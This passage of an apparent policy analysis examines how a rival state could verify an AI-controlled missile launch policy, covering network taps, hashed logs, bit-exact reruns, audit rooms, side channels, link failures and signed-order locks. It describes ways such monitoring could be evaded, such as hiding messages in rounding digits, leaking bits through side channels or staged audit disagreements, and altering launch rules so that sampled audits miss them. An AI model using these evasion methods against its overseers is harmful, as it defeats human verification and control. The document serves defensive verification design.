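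The same alarm is much more worrying in a crisis. During ten tense days, B can expect one false alarm, as in any other ten days. If B also believes there is a 10% chance that A will tamper with the racks in that time, it should expect about one alarm in 11 to be genuine, instead of one in 366. B would be right to take an alarm about 30 times more seriously, even though the sensors have not changed. If the cause turns out to be a faulty cable, A will find B's reaction hard to accept.

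### Resolving an alarm

Cankaya argues that the two sides must agree beforehand on a procedure with increasing levels of disclosure, which ends by attributing the event either to a technical error or to malice. Inspectors who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. If they excused every fault, a cheat could always plead a malfunction. For A's racks, the procedure could have six stages:

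1. **At once.** The guards from both sides record the time and keep everyone away from the racks. The program keeps running. If the alarm concerns only one rack, A may switch to the other.
2. **Within five minutes.** They compare the alarm with the other sensors, the camera pictures from the same minute, and the sensor's own reports on its condition.
3. **Within an hour.** One expert from each side examines the seals and compares them with the reference photographs, without opening anything.
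4. **Within a day, if the sensor was faulty.** They replace it under guard. Both sides examine the old one, and they keep it in case the fault returns.
5. **Within a day, if they have found no cause.** They replace the boards in the affected compartment with guarded spares, clear the memory, reload the program and fit new seals.
6. **Afterwards.** Both governments receive the same short report, which calls the event explained, unexplained or tampering.

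The early stages are quick because most alarms should be resolved there. B would treat the affected rack as unverified from the moment of the alarm until it was resolved. B would not need to accuse A, or A to confess, during that time.

In the fifth stage, A and B replace the boards without learning whether anyone had altered them, whereas IAEA inspectors measure the material again and may find that all of it is there. A laboratory could examine the old boards, as after an ordinary repair, but it might miss a subtle change, and A could remove the evidence along with the memory.

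Both sides also have reasons to cause false alarms deliberately. A could set them off for weeks, until B's guards stopped paying attention, and then tamper with the racks. B could use them to get its experts close to the equipment, or to claim that A's system was unreliable. Counting the alarms gives some protection. A and B normally expect three a month, and at that rate nine or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 22 years. Such a month should lead to a joint technical review, because a high count shows only that something has changed. The cause might as easily be an ageing cooling pump as a deliberate campaign by either government.

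Some alarms will remain unexplained whatever the procedure. If the experts fail to find the cause of one false alarm in a hundred, there will be three or four unexplained false alarms over ten years, in addition to the one real attempt. Even after investigation, then, an unexplained alarm would have only about a one in five chance of being genuine. That chance is far too high to ignore, but far too low to justify breaking off the agreement. B's best response is probably to insist on new boards every time and keep its suspicions to itself, at least until a second unexplained alarm follows soon after the first.

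## Monitoring the system without exposing military secrets

Guards and seals give B some assurance that nobody has changed the hardware. B also wants evidence that A's launch decisions follow the disclosed policy from day to day. A's own records could provide it, but they could also show B how to defeat A's missiles.

### What B could learn without opening a file

B already knows the launch rule and the three kinds of sensor the rule depends on, because A disclosed them. A still has to hide the weights, its sensors' positions, quality and current readings, the alert level of its forces, and the location of the sealed container if it uses one.

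The most valuable of these secrets is probably whether each kind of sensor is working right now. B already knows that blinding one kind would hold back every strike. But a country that jams another's radars usually can't be sure the jamming has worked, and a prudent government would not start a war without being sure. Monitoring would remove that doubt if it showed B that the radar reports had stopped.

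B could learn this without reading a single report. Suppose A has 200 radars and each sends a report every ten seconds, which makes 20 reports a second. If B can count them and the count falls to 15, then 50 radars have gone silent. Other outward signs are just as informative:

| What B might observe | What B could infer | What A could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of traffic on each sensor cable | How many sensors of that kind are working | Send the same amount at all times, using dummy messages |
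| Number of decisions an hour | Alert level and tempo of operations | Run the program at a fixed rate, day and night |
| Time between a sensor report and the answer | Which situations take the program longest | Release every answer after the same delay |
| Power use and heat | When the rack is busy | Keep the load constant with dummy work |
| Dates of software patches | When A found a weakness in the policy | Install patches only on fixed dates |

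Most of these precautions place little burden on a rack that makes a few decisions a second. Fixed patch dates are the exception, because an urgent fault would go unpatched until the next date.

Harack and colleagues discuss a similar problem with weapons that send out hashes of their records. A rival could count the hashes to estimate how many weapons a state has in use. To prevent this, they suggest sending hashes continuously or bundling them by the day or week. A state can also hash many hashes together repeatedly until only one remains. That hash commits the state to the records of all the weapons included without revealing how many there are.

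If A's messages are predictable, B could guess them and check the guesses against the hashes. On a quiet night, for example, most of A's sensor reports may consist of the same few words. Adding random strings to the messages before hashing them prevents this, as before, but B may then suspect A of hiding instructions in the strings. The two sides could generate the strings together, using the coin-flip protocol they used to choose boards at random for inspection.

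### One decision, from the cable to the verdict

A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints everything passing along a cable. In 2026 Cankaya and colleagues designed one for data centres, and Cankaya built a complete checking procedure around it. Neither design was meant for a missile force, so this example adapts the procedure to A's rack and follows it through a single decision. One night the infrared sensors report a hit, the other two kinds report nothing, and the AI withholds a strike.

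1. The reports arrive by optical fibre. A passive splitter sends the same light to the rack and to a tap that B has supplied.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. Another tap does the same to the AI's answer on its way out. The taps run no software and do not interpret what they hash.
3. The hashes pass through a device belonging to A, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and sends it on at slightly random times. This removes anything that B's tap might have hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A further splitter lets B's equipment confirm that A's device has not altered the hashes.
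4. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. A recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
5. A keeps the full record, with an index showing which hashes belong to which decision.
6. Weeks later, B picks some hashes to check, including those from that night. It sends its choice over a one-way link to the audit room, which is inside the guarded site and has no connection to ordinary networks.
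7. A supplies the matching records, the weights and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
8. Three computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, compare the records with the hashes. Each then reruns the decision and checks it against the disclosed policy.
9. If all three reach the same verdict, a short message leaves the room and both sides see it.

B learns that the record was genuine and that the decision followed the policy, but not that the infrared sensors gave a false alarm.

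The procedure can also end early. If A can't produce a record that matches the hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, A may have run another program, supplied a wrong technical detail, or had a fault. If the three computers disagree, no verdict is released and the two sides investigate.

Cankaya points out that a dishonest computer in the audit room could deliberately cause a disagreement to leak one bit of information. He recommends agreeing on a maximum number of disagreements. But a single disagreement can carry more than one bit if B's computer chooses when to cause it. Suppose A's secret alarm threshold is 37, on a scale from 1 to 100. B's computer, which sees the threshold in the audit room, could reveal it to B by causing a disagreement in the 37th of 100 audits. A could prevent this by insisting on a single monthly verdict covering all the audits.

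#### Signals that bypass the tap

The tap is useful only if no data can bypass it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, surveyed the possible routes in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete, and another in which sound carried 17 million bits a second through a steel plate. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

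MIRI proposes metal enclosures, filters, jamming and surprise inspections, and would tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits a second. That limit seems sensible for a civilian data centre, because copying a model with 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years, but it is far too generous for A's rack. One bit is enough to permit a strike, switch a hidden function to a different rule, or reveal to B that A's radars are down. Both the rack and the audit room therefore need much stricter shielding, which is affordable for so few machines.

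### Rerunning a decision exactly

The audit room has to repeat A's calculation and get the same answer. This is difficult because computers round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures gets 100 if it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

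A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software and on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how this order affects the results of models that turn text into lists of numbers. With one common software package, changing the batch size altered the results by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results.

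Such small differences matter because B would have to accept any nearly correct answer. A could then hide messages in the last digits, or blame a real discrepancy on rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that these differences are predictable. He ran language models with unmodified software on several kinds of Nvidia GPU and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever he kept five things the same:

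- the model of the chip
- the software versions
- the weights, in the same numerical format
- the way the work was divided among the chips
- the batch size

Two cards of the same model, rented from different companies, also produced matching results. The only real randomness came from "atomic" operations, in which parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Only some software for compressed models used these operations, so A could avoid them.

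Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of four Nvidia GPUs. It reproduced a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. B therefore doesn't need A's type of chip to check A's work. The check either passes or fails, and the rounding errors also serve as evidence about the hardware. If A secretly processed a second request alongside the declared one, the batch size would change, and usually the last digits of the output would too.

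The method isn't ready for A's rack. The program was not written for speed, and someone would first have to measure how the rack's newer chips round their results. But A has an easier task than a commercial data centre because it can run every decision with the same batch size, or use software that always adds in the same order. An earlier version of such software reduced a system's speed by about 20%, which A could easily tolerate.

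Even a perfect rerun shows only that the approved program gave this answer to these sensor readings, not that the readings were true.

### Why random checks miss the decision that matters

B can't rerun everything in a large data centre, so the civilian designs rely on random samples. By the sampling formula used earlier, *n* random checks all miss a cheating share *p* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

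*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* checks find no violation, B can be 95% confident that the share of records with violations is below 3/*n*. With 300 checks the limit is 1%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%. The total number of records hardly matters, so the rule suits large data centres.

Suppose that A's program makes 10 million decisions a month, or about four a second, and B audits 10,000 of them. If all pass, B can be confident that fewer than 0.03% broke the policy. But 0.03% of 10 million is 3,000 decisions, and a single one could start a war. The chance that B's sample includes one particular decision is 10,000 in 10 million, or 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of catching it, B would have to audit 9.5 million.

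Sampling does catch some kinds of cheating. If A replaced the weights for an hour, about 13,900 decisions would come from the wrong model. If the records include some of the model's intermediate numbers, nearly all of those decisions would fail an exact rerun. B's sample would contain about 14 of them, so B would almost certainly notice.

A change to the launch rule is much harder to detect. If A changes "all three" to "any one" in the ordinary code around the model, the program gives the same answers as before until some sensor reports a hit. At the error rates assumed earlier, there is about a 91% chance that none of the three kinds of sensor gives a false alarm in a given month. In such a month, B could audit all 10 million decisions and find nothing wrong.

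B could check directly for a changed rule by asking for random pieces of the rack's memory, as the technicians did before loading the program. Cankaya proposes timing the replies as well, because reading from working memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server from its neighbour. Even if the right program is in memory, the rack might be running another one.

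### Auditing every permission to launch

A better plan is to audit every decision that could release a weapon, not just a sample. These should be extremely rare, because the policy withholds strikes by default. B would also want to see each case in which at least one kind of sensor reported a hit, since that is where "all three" and "any one" give different answers.

It is hard to find these decisions without alerting B to them. The taps can't distinguish a launch permission from other messages. A's index could identify it, but A might label it as a routine message. Sending permissions over a separate cable would solve that problem, but it would create a worse one, because B would know from a hash from that cable that missiles were about to leave.

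A and B could have the computers in the audit room search the records. At the end of each month, A would load all 10 million records. The computers would check that every hash has a matching record, so that A can't leave one out. They would then find and rerun every permission and every reported hit, along with a random sample of the other records. B would receive one verdict for the month and would not learn how many permissions or reported hits the computers had found. Assuming each record takes up one megabyte, a month's records would total ten terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

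This would almost always catch a single improper permission, provided it passed through the guarded site, but might do so up to a month later. As with any inspection, B would also learn very little from it in a quiet month.

### Does the fear of being caught deter a state?

An audit after the fact can protect B only by deterring cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, introduced the term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats only if it expects to escape detection. They wanted faster ways for parties that distrust each other to calculate something together. In their method, one party sends two encrypted copies of a calculation and the other opens one at random to check it. This gives a 50% chance of catching a cheat, or 90% with ten copies.

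Aumann and Lindell had business, politics and diplomacy in mind, where being caught cheating brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation. Their guarantee doesn't prevent successful cheating, and they warn that one can't assume players would avoid being caught "at any price and under all circumstances".

The designs for data centres rely heavily on the idea that a cheat who is caught even once has lost, which MIRI argues gives the defender the advantage. This is plausible for a secret training project that lasts months, because other countries would have time to respond, but much less plausible for a launch decision. If A destroys most of B's forces in an hour of undetected aggression, B's discovery of the violation three weeks later would hardly mean that A had lost.

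With the invented values used earlier, guaranteed detection deters A until the chance of war exceeds 20%. But if B notices only after the war, when there is no agreement left to lose, A's loss might be 2 instead of 20. A is then tempted once the chance of war exceeds 2%, even though detection is certain. If A plans to start the war, the chance of war is 100%, so only a loss greater than its gain of 100 would deter it.

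Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have been more optimistic. Gubrud and Altmann write in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the prospect of later exposure "should be a sufficient deterrent". They were thinking mainly of weapons used in conventional fighting, where a government expects to survive the war and answer for its conduct. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they add that matters of strategic concern may need stronger measures. A's missile force is clearly a matter of strategic concern.

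Deterrence also depends on who believes the accusation. According to *Calling Out Cheaters*, an honest party in the original covert-adversary model can detect cheating but can't prove it to a judge. The paper proposes methods that produce a certificate others can check. In the audit room, a signed verdict from the third party's computer might serve as that certificate. Exposure would then be more damaging to A, because B's allies and neutral governments would not have to take B's word.

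### Checking before release

B could avoid the delay by checking each decision before it takes effect. The separately trusted computers proposed earlier to guard against hidden functions could do this in pairs, with an output leaving the site only if both machines produce it. This is practical because computations can be rerun exactly, so two machines that haven't been tampered with can produce the same bits. Cankaya notes that aviation, railways and spaceflight already compare the outputs of several computers in this way, usually to guard against faults. In those cases, however, one operator normally runs all the computers.

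If A needs approval from B's computer to launch, B can veto A's defence as if it held one of two launch keys. Even if B never misused the computer, downtime of 0.1% would leave A unable to respond for nearly nine hours a year.

Pakistan feared such a veto when the United States considered giving it technology to help secure its nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues report that Pakistan worried the technology might let the Americans stop it from using the weapons, and that no method available at the time could resolve this worry. Discussing chip licences, they also warn that anyone who holds a required key has an implicit veto, and that every place a key is kept is a weakness for the state that depends on that key.

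The two sides could add a neutral state's computer and require two of the three computers to agree, as with the signatures on patches. But B and the neutral state could then block a strike together, and A and the neutral state could allow one that broke the policy. The neutral government would also have to keep its computer available throughout a war that it had good reason to stay out of.

A more promising change is to let B's computer raise an alarm but not stop the output. A would keep control of its missiles, and B would know within seconds that A had departed from the policy. That might leave B some time to protect its forces, or to ask A what had happened. But false alarms would be dangerous. If random memory errors corrupted one decision in 10 million, there would be one false alarm a month. Both computers should repeat a disputed decision before B's raises the alarm, since a random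 error is unlikely to recur.

The alarm also lets B's computer send one bit at a chosen moment. The computer receives all of A's sensor readings in real time, so it could wait until A's radars went silent and then falsely report a disagreement. A would know that B had cheated, but B might not care if its attack was about to begin. The fear of detection may therefore fail to restrain B for the same reason it fails to restrain A. Delaying the alarm by an hour would make the signal much less useful for an attack, but would also take away most of B's warning.

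| Method | Chance of catching one improper permission | When B finds out | Main danger for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 10,000 decisions in 10 million | 0.1% | Up to a month later | Old secrets may leak |
| Audit of every permission and reported hit | Close to 100% | Up to a month later | Old secrets may leak |
| Paired machines with an alarm | Close to 100% | Within seconds | B may learn when A's sensors are down |
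| Paired machines that must agree | The permission does not leave the site | Before release | B can block every strike |

All four chances apply only if the launch order goes through the guarded site. For a missile force, the monthly audit of every permission looks like the most A could reasonably accept. The alarm might suit less critical systems, and a lock that B can hold shut seems acceptable only for a weapon A could do without.

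### Sealed logs and delayed disclosure

A can reduce the danger further by waiting longer before it opens its records. Gubrud and Altmann worked out an early version of Altmann's plan for recording attacks by remotely controlled weapons. The record includes what the operator saw and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A device beside the console stores the record's hash and the time of the command. They call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design is open to everyone. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits. If suspicion arises later, the state can reveal selected parts of the record.

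They also suggest putting a second glass box on the weapon itself. This box would record when the weapon fired and receive the command's hash from the console. If the weapon fired before the command, or the box never received a hash, the order did not come from the registered console.

This second box could detect launches that a tap at A's rack would miss. If a general orders a launch by telephone, the order never reaches the tap, but a box on the missile would show a launch without a matching permission. However, A would have to register its missiles and let inspectors visit them, which could reveal their number and location. The proof would also arrive after the missile had landed, and the data might be lost in the flight unless the box sent it first or stayed at the launcher.

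Harack and colleagues distinguish between when a state (A) acts, when it commits itself to a record, when its rival (B) can check that record, and when any penalty follows. A can send hashes of its records at once and open the records much later. B will want a shorter delay than A, and if they can't agree, B may get no checks at all. Harack and colleagues think a check made years later could still discourage some misuse or help establish a norm.

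The right delay depends on how long each secret stays useful. Last month's alert level is probably of little use to B. A weak spot in A's radar coverage stays useful until A repairs it, and the position of a large fixed radar may matter for decades. A and B could agree to delay releasing the permissions by a month and detailed sensor data by a year or more. B could then check whether the program applied the rule to the recorded readings, but would have to wait longer to check whether those readings were plausible.

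### When a judgement needs a person

Some checks may be too hard to automate. A computer can easily confirm that all three kinds of sensor reported a hit, but an expert may be needed to decide whether the reports were credible, or whether a retrained model behaves worse than the old one.

Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors into a closed facility, where they see only the material that the inspected state has agreed to show. For each question, the assessors send out a single bit, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant". The signal could be a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building. In a milder precedent, Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms.

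Nobody can erase an assessor's memory. Harack and colleagues mention banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years. They consider isolation unworkable in most situations but possible when an important agreement would otherwise collapse. An assessor could look at the most secret material early in the stay and do less sensitive work for the rest of it.

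Assessors who work on A's rack should stay isolated for at least as long as the secrets they have seen remain sensitive. Someone who has studied the alert records might leave after a few months, but someone who knows the gaps in A's radar coverage might have to stay until A closes them, and A could prolong the stay by postponing the repairs. It would be fairer to fix the term beforehand and hide the sensors' locations from the assessors. A should also expect some assessors to eventually reveal what they have seen.

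### Why weapons are the hardest case

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, mainly because almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it. An enemy who learns a weapon's weakness can destroy the weapon and the people it protects, whereas a competitor who learns the secrets of a data centre that serves the public gains money or time.

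They also give several practical reasons. The owner can change a weapon's software after an inspection. Checks that run on the weapon use up computing power and show the owner what the inspector is testing for. A chip that shuts down when it detects a violation may be unacceptable to any armed force. The laws of war are very hard to express as a test a computer can apply, and human assessors would learn more than they need to know. Governments, meanwhile, have been moving towards softer measures, in which each state applies its own reading of the rules and shows others very little.

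A and B can answer some of this. The rack stays in one room, so guards and seals can make a secret change of software much harder. The audit runs on other machines, without using the rack's computing power or switching the rack off. The disclosed policy is a narrow rule about three kinds of sensor, and a computer can check it without interpreting the laws of war. Harack and colleagues say that keeping logs for later analysis requires no speculative technology. For them, the main political question is whether someone can evaluate the logs without exposing the state's secrets.

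The audit room is meant to allow monitoring without exposing military secrets, but nobody has tested one against a hostile government. State A would be putting its weights and sensor records into a room with a computer built by the country most likely to attack it. Harack and colleagues also observe that states have been somewhat more willing to limit what they build in peacetime than how they use their weapons, and a launch policy only governs use. To limit what a leak could reveal, A might begin with records that are several years old, from sensors it has since replaced. If nothing leaked, the two sides could gradually move to more recent records.

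## Getting decisions to the forces in time

B's audits and alarms cover only what happens inside the guarded site. A also needs the decisions made there to reach its missile crews, over a link that an enemy will try to cut. Keeping the computer under foreign guard 3,000 km away adds very little delay. The much larger risks are that the link fails, which would hurt A, and that the crews take their orders from somewhere else, which would hurt B.

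### A delay budget for State A

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a message takes 15 milliseconds (ms) to get from the racks to A's command post. A message sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 36,000 km up and the same distance down, which takes about 240 ms.

The program's running time varies much more. A's program makes about four decisions a second. If it handles them one at a time, each can take up to 250 ms. A model that writes out 2,000 words of reasoning before it answers would need 20 seconds for the reasoning, at an assumed 100 words a second. A also has to budget time for the slowest decision, because it releases every answer after the same delay so that B can't tell which situations take longest.

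B's checks add almost no delay. Once two machines have both finished, they can compare short outputs in under a millisecond, but if the outputs differ, the program has to run again. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the delay from a device that reads and re-sends the signal on a copper cable at about 60 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel through 12 metres of fibre.

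People are the slowest part of the process. A former launch officer quoted by the National Park Service recalled that crews of the Minuteman, the American land-based missile, could decode an order, fetch the keys from a safe and fire in 60 seconds. They had drilled that routine and had nothing to decide, so one minute is a low estimate for an officer at A's command post who has to judge whether a permission to launch makes sense.

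| Step | Fibre, fast program | Satellite, reasoning program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to site | 15 ms | 240 ms |
| Running the program | 250 ms | 20,000 ms |
| Comparing two outputs | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Site to command post | 15 ms | 240 ms |
| **Total before a person sees it** | **0.28 seconds** | **20.5 seconds** |
| Human confirmation | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| **Total** | **60.3 seconds** | **80.5 seconds** |

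With fibre and the fast program, distance accounts for 30 ms out of a minute. Moving the site to the end of 20,000 km of cable would add only another 170 ms. Speed therefore gives A little reason to refuse a neutral host, though A may have other good reasons.

### How much time each use allows

The shortest deadlines are in close-in air defence. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about 1.6 km away, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At about 1,100 km/h, which Tollast gives as the typical speed of such missiles, the missile was five seconds from the ship. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) puts it within a nautical mile, which is at most six seconds away at the same speed.

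A ship at sea has no fibre link, so the Gravely would have had to ask a remote site for permission by satellite. Sending the question, running the fast program and returning the answer would have taken 0.73 seconds, during which the missile would have covered about 220 metres. That leaves time for a single yes or no, but the gun has to keep correcting its aim, and one lost message could lead to the loss of the ship. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes the Phalanx, the gun that the Gravely used, as a standalone system whose automated responses are faster than human reactions. The guarded site is therefore too far away to control such a gun. It could issue a standing permission each morning, but shipboard software that B's guards never see would then decide when to fire.

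Defences against missiles from the same region have minutes to respond. American satellites detect the heat of a launch and send an alert within seconds, according to Deccan Herald's *A web of sensors*. The remaining time depends on the weapon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) attributes Israel's shorter warning of Iran's ballistic missiles, compared with drones and cruise missiles, to their short flight. The Times of Israel reported that during one evening of Iranian attacks, the public had one to three minutes between the first alert and the sirens, instead of the usual four to eight. Interceptor crews work to different timings, but these civilian warnings give an idea of the scale. RUSI's *The United Kingdom* (2026) gives a headline figure of 20 minutes for a missile fired from Iran at Britain.

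If A had only one minute to respond, running the fast program and sending data over its cables would take half a percent of that time, but human confirmation would take the whole minute. A could use a distant guarded computer for this kind of defence, but perhaps only if it let the computer act without human confirmation.

Intercontinental missiles allow more time. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, puts the flight from Russia to the United States at around 30 minutes, or half that for missiles from submarines close to the coast. Much of this goes on detection and launch. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of how an American president would order a nuclear strike, gives these times:

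- Radar could confirm the attack about 10 minutes after launch.
- Sending the president's order takes about 1 minute.
- Land-based missiles could fire 2 minutes after the order arrives.
- Submarines need about 15 minutes.

Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service cite estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives at most 12. The fast program and its cables would use 0.05% of 10 minutes, and even the reasoning program, connected by satellite, would use only 3.4%. Time to think is scarce, and Congress has asked for a study of ways to give the president more of it. The result was *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

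State A's policy avoids this deadline. Its AI withholds strikes until three kinds of sensor indicate that A *has been hit*, so no permission can come before the first warhead lands. A therefore gains nothing by saving a few seconds while B's missiles are in the air, but it needs sensors, a site, a link and missiles that still work after it has been hit. American presidents have a similar option. The Congressional Research Service points out that submarine-based missiles might survive an attack, so the response could wait.

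Planning a campaign takes even longer. Knight-Boyle reports that American planners can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but would not have time in a crisis to plan one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. If we assume a plan takes 12 hours, a half-second delay would not matter and an hour without contact would be only a nuisance.

Drones differ because jamming can cut the link completely, so the answer may never arrive. When the link works, a drone at 100 km/h flies 13 metres during a satellite round trip, which makes steering awkward but doesn't matter for a decision about whether to attack at all. Harack and colleagues note that electronic warfare substantially reduces the range and usefulness of remotely piloted weapons that depend on signals through open air. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable also limits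 their range.

| Use | Time available | Share used by the fast program and its link | Does distance rule out a remote site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in air defence | 5–6 seconds | About 14%, by satellite | Yes for aiming, no for standing permissions |
| Theatre missile defence | Minutes | 0.5% of one minute | No, though a human check may not fit |
| Intercontinental missile warning | Up to about 10 minutes for the decision | 0.05% | No |
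| A's response after a hit | As long as its missiles survive | Negligible | No |
| Campaign planning | Hours or more | Negligible | No |
| Drones under jamming | None while the link is jammed | Does not apply | No, but jamming does |

### Why survival matters more than speed

Two links that each work 99.9% of the time, if they fail independently, are both down for

0.001 × 0.001 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32 seconds a year

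As with seals and cameras, though, this figure is wrong if the links share even a small weakness. If one outage in a hundred affects both links, for example because they share a tunnel or power station, A is cut off for nearly six minutes a year.

The figure of 32 seconds does not hold against an enemy, because B has no reason to cut one cable and leave the other. It is also an average over a year in which A hardly ever needs the link, and B would cut the cables in the hour when A does.

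Cables can fail together in peacetime too. In November 2024, two data cables under the Baltic Sea, one between Lithuania and Sweden and one between Finland and Germany, broke within about a day of each other. Repairs took roughly ten days, enough to cut a cable's availability for the year to 97%. A government in A's position would have had trouble telling whether a ship had dragged its anchor through carelessness or a war was beginning.

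Adding more links of the same kind helps little. Suppose B has a 90% chance of cutting any one cable. A would need 44 cables to bring the chance of losing all of them below 1%. If each link instead required a different kind of attack, and B had a 30% chance of success with each, four links would be enough. Both calculations assume the attacks are independent, which understates the risk to A.

The United States has spent decades adding different kinds of communication link to its nuclear forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes command posts in buildings, on the ground and in the air, as well as a system from 1961 in which a missile carrying a transmitter would broadcast launch codes in flight if leaders had no other way to send them. Knight-Boyle adds that aircraft can pass the president's order to missile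 crews, submarines and bombers, and can launch Minuteman missiles themselves if the control centres on the ground are out of action.

Such links can be slow and still suffice, because the order is reportedly only about 150 characters long. A radio that sends 50 bits a second (an assumed rate for a very slow but robust link) would need 24 seconds to send it, 1,600 times the delay of A's fibre. For a decision that A takes only after a hit, A should accept that delay in exchange for a link that still works.

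Getting information *into* the site is harder. In the earlier example, A's radars sent 20 reports a second. At an assumed 1,000 bits each, that is 400 times what the slow radio can carry. A could have a computer near the sensors reduce everything to "hit" or "no hit" and send only that. But making the link more robust in this way would move part of the decision outside the site, where B has no guards and A could alter the computer so that it always reported a hit.

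A could also put the spare rack in a second guarded site, far from the first, so that B would have to cut off both. Putting the backup in an aircraft, as the United States does, would suit A less well. Knight-Boyle reports that the main airborne command posts deploy to random bases so that an enemy can't find them, but B's guards would have to travel with A's rack and would know where it was.

### What the forces do when the link fails

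No design guarantees that the link will survive, so A has to tell its crews beforehand what to do if they lose contact. Anyone who would benefit from the crews following that instruction then has a reason to cut the link.

If the crews **hold fire** when they lose contact, B can stop A from using its missiles by cutting the cable and jamming A's signals. Holding fire is the natural reading of the disclosed policy, which withholds strikes by default, and the safest choice if a ship's anchor breaks the cable. In a crisis, though, A might be tempted to abandon the policy before it loses contact with the crews.

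The crews could instead **follow a stored rule**. American presidents once relied on such rules. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. In 1961 White House adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Later orders, code-named Furtherance, called for an automatic full nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. According to Knight-Boyle, the response would have struck both the Soviet Union and China, so either country could have been destroyed for an attack by the other. At a meeting in October 1968, every adviser recommended major changes, and Johnson made them.

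A stored rule that permits a launch removes B's reason to cut the link, but it gives a third country that wants a war between A and B a reason to cut it. Cutting the link might also suit A if the stored rule is looser than the disclosed policy. A could store the same three-sensor rule with the forces. That would be fairer, but B would have to verify every computer that held a copy, and there would be little point in guarding the original.

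The third possibility is to **revert to national control**, so that A's leaders and commanders decide for themselves. B then has little reason to cut the link, because that would release A from the policy restraining it. But A has a strong reason to cut its own cable, since it could blame a fishing boat and escape the agreement without formally leaving it.

| Default when the link fails | What B gains by cutting it | What A gains by cutting it | After an accident |
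|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A cannot launch | Nothing | A is defenceless until repairs are complete |
| Stored rule that permits a launch | Very little | A looser rule, if it stored one | A broken cable might help start a war |
| National control | Very little | Freedom from the disclosed policy | A's leaders decide, and B has no assurance |

A mixture seems best, in which the crews hold fire for a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, and then come under national control. If B cut the link, it would disarm A for only 12 hours, and A's submarines would probably survive that long. If A cut the link itself, B would have 12 hours to ask why. But each extra hour gives B both more warning that A is leaving the agreement and more time to attack A without a reply. A force that depended on missiles at fixed, known sites could accept only a very short wait.

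### Orders that never pass through the site

B can't see whether A's crews follow the decisions sent from the guarded site. Even if custody of the hardware proves that the disclosed program ran and decided against a strike, one of A's generals could still order one by telephone.

A human check does not cause this problem by itself. If a launch needs both the program's permission and an officer's confirmation, the officer can only make A more restrained than the disclosed policy requires. If either is enough, an officer can launch without the program's permission, so the policy does not restrain A. Custody of the hardware does not show B which rule applies, because that depends on A's procedures at the other end of the cable.

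A will want to keep the second route. Cortino and Murphy describe the American "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, in any conditions, and nobody must ever be able to launch without the president's authority. The "always" half requires many alternative routes, so that no single break can stop an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American command system has about 250 separate parts. Every route that doesn't pass through the guarded site makes A's deterrent more likely to survive, but also gives A a way around the disclosed policy.

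B could ask to guard all the routes by which orders reach the weapons, but it would have to inspect A's whole command system and be sure it had found every route. Recorders on the missiles, as in the glass-box scheme, would show an unauthorised launch only afterwards. Preventing one requires weapons that reject orders from anywhere except the guarded hardware.

### Weapons that obey only signed orders

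Each missile could carry a lock that opens only for an order signed by the guarded site. It might work like this:

1. When the two sides commission the rack, it generates a pair of keys inside its enclosure. The private key stays there. Technicians put the public key into the lock on every missile.
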